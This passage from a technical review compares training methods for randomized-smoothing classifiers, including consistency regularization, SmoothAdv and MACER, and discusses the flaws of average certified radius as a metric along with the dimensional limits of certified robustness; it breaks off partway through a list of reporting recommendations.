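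The penalty needs more than one noisy copy. With m = 1, the average is the prediction itself, so the disagreement is zero. The cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy, so the penalty would then only reward confidence. Jeong and Shin write that the whole penalty vanishes in this case, which is not strictly correct.

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs returns (0.9, 0.1) on one noisy copy of a cat and (0.5, 0.5) on the other. The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the penalty is the mean of two cross-entropies:

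- first copy: −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76
- second copy: −0.7 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

The penalty is therefore about 0.73. Of this, 0.61 is the entropy of the average prediction, and only 0.12 is disagreement, measured as the mean KL divergence of the two predictions from their average. With β = 20, the penalty contributes 14.6 to the total, far more than the label loss of about 0.40.

### Why the entropy part matters

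The entropy part, which makes up most of the penalty in this example, pushes the average prediction away from a tie. A KL penalty alone would not do this, because it is zero when every copy receives (0.5, 0.5). Such a classifier could be stable in theory, because the certificate depends on votes, not confidence, but in practice small fluctuations flip predictions this close to a tie, which keeps p_A low.

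Jeong and Shin tested this on MNIST at σ = 1.0. They compared penalties by certified accuracy (in per cent) and average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero.

| Penalty | β | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian training) | 0 | 1.620 | 96.4 | 10.8 |
| Squared difference | 20 | 1.677 | 93.6 | 18.4 |
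| Squared difference | 100 | 1.570 | 91.5 | 14.3 |
| KL divergence | 20 | 1.713 | 94.0 | 21.4 |
| KL divergence | 100 | 1.683 | 92.7 | 22.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 1.750 | 92.5 | 26.8 |

The effective strength of a given β depends on the penalty, so the fairest comparison is between rows with similar accuracy at radius 0. KL divergence at β = 100 and cross-entropy at β = 20 have almost the same accuracy there (92.7% and 92.5%), but certified accuracy at radius 2.5 is about four points higher with cross-entropy. Jeong and Shin also observed that, at large β, the squared difference and the KL divergence often made predictions nearly uniform.

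The entropy term can make a confident mistake score better than an undecided prediction. Take a hard photograph of a cat and β = 20. If the network returns (0.5, 0.5) for cat and dog on both copies, the loss is 0.69 + 20 × 0.69 ≈ 14.6. If it returns (0.01, 0.99) on both, the loss is only 4.61 + 20 × 0.056 ≈ 5.7. The confident mistake has the lower loss for any β above about 6, whereas a pure KL penalty would always favour the undecided prediction. Cross-entropy therefore yields larger radii partly by discouraging uncertainty, even where uncertainty is warranted.

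A later revision of the method gives the two parts separate weights, β for the disagreement and usually 0.5 for the entropy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and β = 10, its ACR is 0.720, compared with 0.725 for the single-weight version. The results below are for the single-weight version.

### Stability training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already trained smoothed classifiers with a consistency penalty. They derived an early certificate that grows with the gap between the top two vote shares, and reasoned that a network can learn to withstand random noise far more easily than attacks. To widen the gap they used the stability training of Zheng and colleagues, with its label loss on the clean image only:

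H(y, F(x)) + β · H(F(x), F(x + η))

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of images at a radius of 0.14, with an accuracy of 80.5% on unperturbed images. They report that stability training generally works better than Gaussian training.

Jeong and Shin could not confirm this on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, stability training reached an ACR of 0.521, compared with 0.525 for Gaussian training, and it was also slightly behind at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. On MNIST it was slightly ahead. The two teams used different networks and certificates, so both findings may hold in their own settings, but neither suggests a large benefit.

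Jeong and Shin attribute the weak result to requiring the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images. That requirement made sense for Zheng and colleagues, who wanted good accuracy on clean images. But a smoothed classifier runs its base classifier only on noisy images, so the base classifier's accuracy on clean ones is of no direct use. Stability training also collapsed to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every noise level when its weight was 5 or more, while the penalty between noisy copies still trained normally at β = 20.

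### SmoothAdv

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier:

1. Draw m noise samples for a training image.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation, within an ℓ2 budget, that lowers the correct class's average probability over the m noisy copies. Every step of the attack reuses the same noise.
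3. Add the same noise samples to the perturbed image, and train the network on the resulting copies with the correct label.

The attack has to raise the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the separate losses. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.0001 nearly doubles the average loss, from 2.4 to 4.7, but only moves the average probability from 0.455 to 0.450. An attacker who maximises the average loss can therefore use the whole perturbation budget on copies that the classifier already gets wrong. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average loss and found it ineffective.

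Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, and its certified results were noticeably worse. SmoothAdv produces a better base classifier, but the certificate still comes from the usual vote. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

The drawbacks are that training is slow, because the attack must run before each update, and that the user must choose the type of attack, the number of steps, the budget and m. Salman and colleagues trained hundreds of models to explore these choices, and later papers usually compare their results with the best of them at each noise level.

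### MACER

Zhai and colleagues wanted to increase the certified radius directly and without attacks. Their method, MACER, gets around the zero gradient by averaging probabilities instead of counting votes. If p̄_y is the average probability of the correct class over the noisy copies, and p̄_c that of the strongest rival, then

soft radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̄_c))

The soft radius changes smoothly with the weights and is a valid radius for a classifier that averages probabilities. MACER penalises images whose soft radius is too small, but only if the average prediction is right. Misclassified images contribute only to the label loss. Jeong and Shin's penalty applies to every image, so it also stabilises wrong answers.

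Maximising the soft radius without a limit makes training unstable, because Φ⁻¹ becomes steep near 1. Its slope is about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and 2,500 at 0.9999, so a few very confident images would dominate the gradient. MACER therefore gives no further reward once an image's soft radius reaches a threshold. Zhai and colleagues set this threshold at 4σ, just above the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify (3.81σ).

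Jeong and Shin object that SmoothAdv and MACER rule out good solutions by using average probabilities as a stand-in for votes. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, that class wins every vote and the image receives the largest possible radius, 1.9 at σ = 0.5. In a two-class problem the soft radius is only 0.13, so MACER would keep training the network to be more confident. MACER partly remedies this by multiplying the class scores by 16 before computing the soft radius, which turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.998. The objection also partly applies to the cross-entropy penalty, because its entropy term rewards confidence.

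To illustrate the difference, Jeong and Shin made 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST image and plotted the margin for each, which is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely other class. Consistency training gave lower but more uniform margins than Gaussian training, SmoothAdv or MACER. This result fits their account but comes from a single image.

### Results on CIFAR-10

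Jeong and Shin trained the same 110-layer network as Cohen and colleagues and certified the full test set with 100,000 votes per image. The table gives the ACR and the certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5. "Tuned" SmoothAdv is the best model that Salman and colleagues released for this noise level.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
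| Gaussian + consistency, β = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 16.1 |
| Gaussian + consistency, β = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 23.9 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 24.0 |

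With β = 20, consistency training has the highest ACR in the table but loses 6.7 points of accuracy at radius 0. With β = 10, it loses less than a point there and still gains 14 points at radius 1.0. Raising β from 10 to 20 lowers accuracy by 5.8 points at radius 0 and raises it by 4.9 at radius 1.75, while the ACR barely changes. For most purposes, β = 10 looks like the better choice.

Consistency training certifies more images than tuned SmoothAdv at radius 1.0 and below, but fewer at radius 1.5 and beyond, despite its higher ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) later found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that all these methods raise the ACR by making easy images more stable while hard ones get worse. The next section discusses this problem.

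At σ = 0.25, consistency training with β = 20 raised the ACR from 0.424 to 0.551 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.7 points, to 75.9%. MACER had a lower ACR (0.531) but higher accuracy at radius 0 (79.5%). At σ = 1.0, tuned SmoothAdv had a higher ACR than consistency training (0.785 against 0.742). Adding the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv raised its ACR to 0.799 at σ = 1.0 but did not improve it at σ = 0.5 (0.716 against 0.717).

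Jeong and Shin's figures for MACER are lower than those its designers reported. At σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues reported an ACR of 0.726, while Jeong and Shin measured 0.691 for the released model. Jeong and Shin attributed the difference to the test images, since the original code certified 500 consecutive images and they certified all 10,000. If they are right, changing the test images changed the ACR by more than the difference between consistency training and tuned SmoothAdv.

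Another reviewer of Jeong and Shin noted that the results came from single training runs. Jeong and Shin addressed this only for MNIST, where the ACR of consistency training had a standard deviation of at most 0.0025 over five runs. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, the gain over Gaussian training is far too large to be chance, and even the lead of 0.020 over tuned SmoothAdv is probably real. On MNIST, however, SmoothAdv had a slightly higher ACR than consistency training at all three noise levels.

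### ImageNet and training time

On ImageNet, Jeong and Shin used β = 10 and certified 500 test images.

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.733 | 57 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian + consistency | 0.809 | 54 | 41 | 37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.825 | 54 | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.875 | 44 | 33 | 26 | 12 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian + consistency | 1.008 | 41 | 34 | 30 | 18 |
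| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The penalty helps here too, though less than on CIFAR-10, and SmoothAdv still does slightly better. One percentage point is five images in this test, so the differences between consistency training and SmoothAdv at individual radii mean little.

The stronger case for consistency training is its cost. On one graphics processor, for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin measured these training times:

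| Training | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| MACER | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 3.0 |

MACER needs more memory because it uses 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10. Zhai and colleagues reported much longer training times, 61.6 hours for MACER and 82.9 for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25, on different hardware and with different settings. Both teams found MACER faster than SmoothAdv, but the ratios depend heavily on the set-up. Neither set of figures includes the search for good settings. Including it would favour consistency training further, because only β needs much tuning.

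The advantage may be smaller on ImageNet, for which Jeong and Shin report no training times. The SmoothAdv models there used one attack step and one noise sample, so they needed one gradient computation for the attack and one for the update, about the same work as training on two noisy copies.

### Varying β, m and the network

On MNIST at σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin increased β until training failed.

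| β | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 (%) | At radius 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.620 | 96.4 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1.707 | 96.0 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 1.741 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 1.743 | 94.2 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 1.750 | 92.5 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 1.713 | 87.4 | 29.9 |
| 35 | 1.654 | 81.6 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 0.432 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

Up to β = 35, increasing β lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. The first step, to β = 1, produces more than half of the total gain in ACR and lowers accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.4 points.

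At β = 40 the network collapses. Its accuracy is 11.3% at every radius tested, about what a classifier would score by predicting the same digit for every image, and every image receives the largest possible radius, 3.81. The ACR of 0.43 confirms this, since it is 11.3% of 3.81. The robust error is zero and the natural error is close to 90%.

Jeong and Shin regard this extreme as desirable because it shows that β controls the whole range between accuracy and robustness. But the control is uneven, with accuracy at radius 0 falling by 15 points between β = 0 and β = 35 and then by 70 points in the next step. In the later revision with two weights, the decline starts earlier, and accuracy is down to 73% at β = 25.

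The number of noisy copies, m, matters much less. With β = 20 on MNIST at σ = 1.0, raising m from 2 to 4 and then to 8 increased the ACR from 1.750 to 1.762 and then to 1.771. At the two lower noise levels, the gain was below 0.01. Each extra copy requires another pass through the network, so m = 2 is the sensible default.

Jeong and Shin also trained two other networks on CIFAR-10, keeping σ = 0.5 and β = 20. The ACR rose from 0.524 to 0.699 for a 20-layer residual network and from 0.494 to 0.679 for a 40-layer DenseNet. Both results were slightly better than those of SmoothAdv with fixed settings (0.692 and 0.671). The SmoothAdv settings tuned for the 110-layer network did worse on these two networks than the fixed settings.

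They conclude that their choice of β transfers very well. This holds for the ACR, but accuracy at radius 0 fell by 10.3 points on the 20-layer network and 10.8 on DenseNet, compared with 6.7 on the 110-layer network. A user who moves to another network should therefore check β again.

### Choosing σ and β

The noise level comes first because it limits the radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with β = 20 throughout.

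| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 59.0 | 43.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.75 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 32.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 37.8 | 28.4 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |

With consistency training, the best noise level at every radius is the smallest one whose cap lies above that radius. This does not hold for Gaussian training, which at radius 0.75 certifies 25.1% of images with σ = 0.25 and 32.5% with σ = 0.5, because without the penalty few images have certified radii close to the cap. Consistency training therefore allows less noise for the same radius, which raises overall accuracy.

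A β of 10 is a reasonable starting point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A larger value helps mainly when the target radius is close to the cap. For example, at radius 1.75 with σ = 0.5, raising β from 10 to 20 increases certified accuracy from 16.1% to 21.0%. If β stays at 10, σ = 1.0 is the better choice for that radius, with a certified accuracy of 18.4%.

The safest way to choose β is to try a few values and compare certified accuracy at the target radius and accuracy at radius 0 on held-out images. The ACR is a poor guide, since on MNIST it changed by less than 0.01 between β = 5 and β = 20 while accuracy at radius 0 fell by 2.5 points. A user should also check how often the network predicts each class, because a classifier that is beginning to collapse will predict some classes too rarely.

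## Judging a certified result: average radius, hard inputs and the limits of the guarantee

Papers usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. The average certified radius (ACR) is the area under that curve. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, estimating the area from certified accuracies at radius steps of 0.25 gives about 0.53, close to the measured ACR of 0.525.

The area under the curve does not show at which radii the curve is high. Sun and colleagues certified networks trained with the consistency penalty on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

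| σ | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 75.8 | 57.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.757 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |

Ranking the three noise levels by certified accuracy at radius 0.5 reverses their ranking by ACR. A user who expects perturbations of norm 0.5 and chooses the noise level by ACR would lose almost 20 points of certified accuracy.

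### A constant classifier with a high average radius

As with the MNIST network that collapsed at β = 40, every image that a constant classifier labels correctly receives the largest possible radius. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that such a classifier can reach any ACR, given enough votes. With K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the test images. With n votes per image, a classifier that always predicts this class therefore has

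ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. (The formula they print for the required n has its fraction upside down, but the argument is sound.)

A constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of votes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it is 0.19 with 100,000 votes, and matching the 0.737 that Jeong and Shin reached would take about 10⁵⁰ votes. With ten classes, the flaw that the theorem reveals in the definition of ACR is therefore not a practical danger.

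With two classes, the flaw appears at ordinary numbers of votes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, so it gets half the inputs wrong. The other has a p_A of 0.9 for the correct class on every input, so it gets them all right.

| Votes | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
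| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 votes, the confidence bound for the accurate classifier is only about 0.71, which greatly reduces its radius. More votes tighten the bound, and at 100 votes the accurate classifier scores higher than the constant one. But the accurate classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, whereas the constant classifier's has no limit, so the constant classifier scores higher again at 200 votes and above. With the usual 100,000 votes, the constant classifier would score about 1.9, and the accurate classifier, which is never wrong, would score just under 1.3.

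### Why easy images dominate the average

The cause is the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1, which is also why MACER had to limit its reward for confidently classified images. Sun and colleagues use p_A for the correct class's share of the votes, so it can be close to 0. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects the classification of only nine more noisy copies in a thousand, but with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes it lengthens the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. An image gains the same amount when p_A rises from 0 to 0.76, which changes its classification from wrong to right.

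An image contributes nothing to the ACR while p_A is below 1/2, so raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the ACR. The ACR can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose training raises p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 on another. The first image gains about 0.76 in radius and the second loses only 0.52, so the average rises even though the second image is now misclassified.

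### What trained networks do with hard images

No training method uses the ACR as a loss, so its bias may not affect the trained networks. To check whether it does, Sun and colleagues compared the distribution of p_A on CIFAR-10 under several training methods. Consistency training, SmoothAdv and the other specialised methods produced more images with p_A near 1 than Gaussian training did, but also more with p_A near 0. This fits the design of the consistency penalty, which stabilises wrong answers as well as right ones.

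They also measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which indicates how strongly an image influences training. Here, an image is easy if its p_A is above 0.5 and hard if it is below. SmoothMix and CAT-RS are later methods for training smoothed classifiers.

| Training (σ = 0.5) | Ratio, easy to hard | Gradient norm, easy | Gradient norm, hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
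| Gaussian | 0.45 | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.60 | 5.62 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 30.45 | 7.12 | 0.76 |

The losses have different scales, so only the ratios can be compared between methods. Every specialised method shifts the balance towards easy images. Consistency training shifts it least, and hard images still have the larger gradients. The ratio alone does not explain the ACR, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency training but a lower ACR.

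Consistency training certified fewer images than Gaussian training at small radii. At σ = 0.5, it certified 64.1% of images at radius 0, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian training. Both certified 57.6% at radius 0.25, and consistency training certified more at larger radii. Sun and colleagues gave Gaussian training four noisy copies of each image per step, which raised its ACR from 0.525 to 0.562. Some of the gain that Jeong and Shin reported may therefore have come from the extra noisy copy rather than the penalty.

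### Matching the best ACR by neglecting hard images

If the ACR favours training that focuses on easy images, a method designed to ignore the hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues built such a method by making three changes to Gaussian training.

1. Partway through training (after 70 of 150 passes through the data at σ = 0.5), discard every image whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
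2. Every ten passes, estimate each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies, and show images with larger radii more often.
3. When the network labels a noisy copy correctly, use PGD to look for different noise of the same ℓ2 norm that makes it fail, and train on that instead. Gaussian noise has the same probability density at every point of equal norm. Noisy copies that the network already gets wrong stay as they are, so the extra effort goes to easy images.

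On CIFAR-10, the new method reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. Its averages over three runs were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so it tied with CAT-RS at the two lower noise levels and clearly beat it only at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it fell slightly short of the best earlier results but achieved 85% to 97% of their gain over Gaussian training.

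At σ = 0.5, discarding a fifth of the images without the other changes raised the ACR from 0.562 to 0.627 and left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (68.4% against 68.7%). The model was apparently already failing on most of the discarded images. The third change caused most of the loss in accuracy. On its own, it lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by almost five points. How much a method harms accuracy on hard images therefore depends on both the noise level and how it treats those images.

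The metric has been influential. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten modified the network or its training and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten, including Jeong and Shin's, based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the ACR with the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many votes, such as 100,000. For every p from 0.5 to 1, this distribution gives the share of images whose correct class has a p_A of at least p. One classifier beats another only if its share is at least as high at every p, so two methods often can't be ranked. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS beats consistency training, but no method beats Gaussian training at any noise level, because Gaussian training always has the highest shares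 for p between 0.5 and about 0.65.

The distribution can also be used to predict results for other numbers of votes without running the network again. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 votes and α = 0.01, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' own network, 31.6% of images reach that level, so a device limited to 100 votes should certify about that share, compared with 36.5% at 100,000 votes.

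Conversely, an image with radius r has a p_A of at least Φ(r/σ). Consistency training at σ = 0.5 certifies 35.9% of images at radius 1.0, so about that share have a p_A above 0.977. At a fixed noise level, the distribution of p_A therefore contains the same information as a full certified accuracy curve. Its advantage is that it does not depend on α or, when the sample is large, on the number of votes. It is less useful for comparing noise levels, because a p_A of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0.

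For comparisons with a fixed number of votes, Sun and colleagues recommend giving the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. Their CIFAR-10 results then look like this, in per cent:

| Radius | Gaussian | Consistency | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
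| 1.5 | 13.1 | 22.9 | 29.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |

Much of the earlier progress holds up under this test. Consistency training loses 5.5 points to Gaussian training at radius 0, but it certifies more images at every other radius, and nearly three times as many at radius 2.0. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress at large radii. However, the method they designed to exploit the ACR also beats consistency training at every radius in the table. This is awkward for their argument, because a method can apparently neglect hard images during training and still do well by their preferred measure.

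No single classifier achieves a whole column of this table, because each radius may use a different noise level σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) try to get closer by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network, trained partly with Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty, selects σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On CIFAR-10, this system certified 70.5% of images at radius 0, 45.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. Choosing the best fixed σ for each radius gave 86.6%, 57.0% and 4.9% at the same radii. The single system therefore still falls well short at small radii.

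Varying σ between inputs can also invalidate the certificate, since an attacker might change the noise level by perturbing the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that the guarantee holds as long as σ stays constant within the certified radius. They certify the choice of σ and the choice of class separately, keep the smaller radius and add the two error probabilities. Some earlier methods omitted this step, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which one of them reports an invalid radius.

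### Shrinking regions and unequal classes

Voting harms some classes more than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trace this to the shape of each class's decision region, the set of inputs to which the base classifier assigns that class. Near the edge of a compact region, most noisy copies of an input fall outside it and are counted as votes for a neighbouring class, so the region shrinks, and with enough noise it disappears. The "dog" region disappeared this way in Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, so the smoothed classifier predicted "cat" everywhere.

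In high dimensions, smoothing can eliminate even a region that looks large. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with c classes, a ball-shaped region of radius R in d dimensions disappears once σ exceeds R√(c/d). Gaussian noise has a typical norm of σ√d, so when the radius is smaller than this, most noisy copies of even the ball's centre fall outside it. With two classes, any cone-shaped region narrower than a half-space also shrinks, even though it is unbounded.

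They conclude from the same bound that no image of a class can be certified at σ above 0.707 if the class's region lies within the smallest ball containing all valid images. The class regions of real networks evidently extend beyond this ball, since Cohen and colleagues certified 47% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0. Training with Gaussian noise helps by teaching the network to classify inputs with pixel values far outside the normal range.

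It does not make the classes equal, however. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise and measured accuracy for each class.

| σ | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) | ACR | Mean radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
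| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the ACR hardly changes while accuracy on the worst class halves. The values in the last column are even more misleading, since they keep rising while the classifier fails on whole classes. In one example at σ = 1.0, accuracy was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found the same pattern in smoothed classifiers, with high error on cats and dogs and low error on cars and ships. Ordinary adversarial training showed a similar disparity.

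Training with noise enlarges compact regions, which partly offsets the shrinkage. At high noise levels, some compact classes expand so far that they crowd out others. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies per image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to about 52% at σ = 0.5. With 50 copies it fell to 0%, which looks more like a failed training run than a trend.

The consistency penalty might widen these gaps, because it pushes p_A on hard images towards 0 and some classes contain far more hard images than others. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) targets the worst class. Jin, Huang and colleagues build a table of how often the classifier mistakes images of each class for every other class, and penalise the table's largest eigenvalue. Their theorem bounds the worst class's error on new images by a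 multiple of that eigenvalue plus a term that depends on the network and the amount of data. They report better certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

### Certificates for attacked images

In research, the certificate applies to a clean test image with a known label. A deployed system receives an image that someone may already have altered, and that image can also be certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate therefore gives no information about whether an attack has already happened. They conclude that certified defences may offer "more security theater than actual security", and warn that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search.

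A certificate can still show that an attack did not change the classifier's answer. If the attacker's budget is at most ε and the received image has a certified radius above ε, the original image lies within that radius and would have received the same answer. This reasoning fails if the attacker can exceed ε and push the image deep into another class's region. Even when it holds, the shared answer may be wrong. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification by arguing that robustness to small perturbations is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and that certificates are valuable because they end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Both positions are reasonable, since meeting a minimal requirement can be worthwhile even if it does not make a system secure.

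### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most work on adversarial training uses ℓ∞ budgets, while smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most ε√d, where d is the number of values. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3072 ≈ 55.4, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives

0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

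The usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Jeong and Shin's network at σ = 0.5 and β = 20 certified 21.0% of images at radius 1.75, so its certified accuracy at 8/255 is at least 21%. Mądry and colleagues' network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 at this budget, but without a guarantee. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, for which √d is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to 0.33/255, less than one brightness level, and 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2.

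The conversion works well at small budgets. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) combined smoothing with a consistency penalty between noisy copies of clean and attacked images. They certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unperturbed images. The best certified method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%.

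Their main result is that changing the type of noise cannot remove the factor of √d. The argument has four steps.

1. A guarantee that covers every base classifier requires noise whose distribution barely changes when an attacker shifts it. Otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change the vote.
2. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows at least d/2 shifts at right angles to one another, each with an ℓ2 length of roughly ε√d.
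3. To hide a shift of a given length, the noise must have a spread of about that length in the same direction.
4. Adding up the directions shows that the noise in a typical pixel must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d.

The result describes how the required noise grows, but gives little indication of how much is needed at a particular size. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 0.5 between the top two vote shares, the bound requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.09.

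Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give more concrete limits for noise that is independent in each pixel. In a two-class problem with p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.33σ/√d, and no other noise of this kind with the same σ can certify more than 7.07σ/√d. Uniform noise cannot certify more than about 3.5σ/d, which on CIFAR-10 is less than a thirtieth of the Gaussian radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also finds that Gaussian noise is optimal in its dependence on d, up to a constant.

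Larger images tolerate more noise, which can offset the growth of √d. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels a side and doubled σ, the certified accuracy curves stayed similar. The limits apply only to certificates that rely solely on the vote shares and must hold for every base classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes gathering more information about the base classifier to certify larger radii without changing its accuracy.

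### What to report

A reader can judge a certified result only if the paper supplies enough detail to rebuild the curve and see who bears the cost. It should give:

- the norm, σ, α, the number of votes, and the number of test images and how the researchers chose them;
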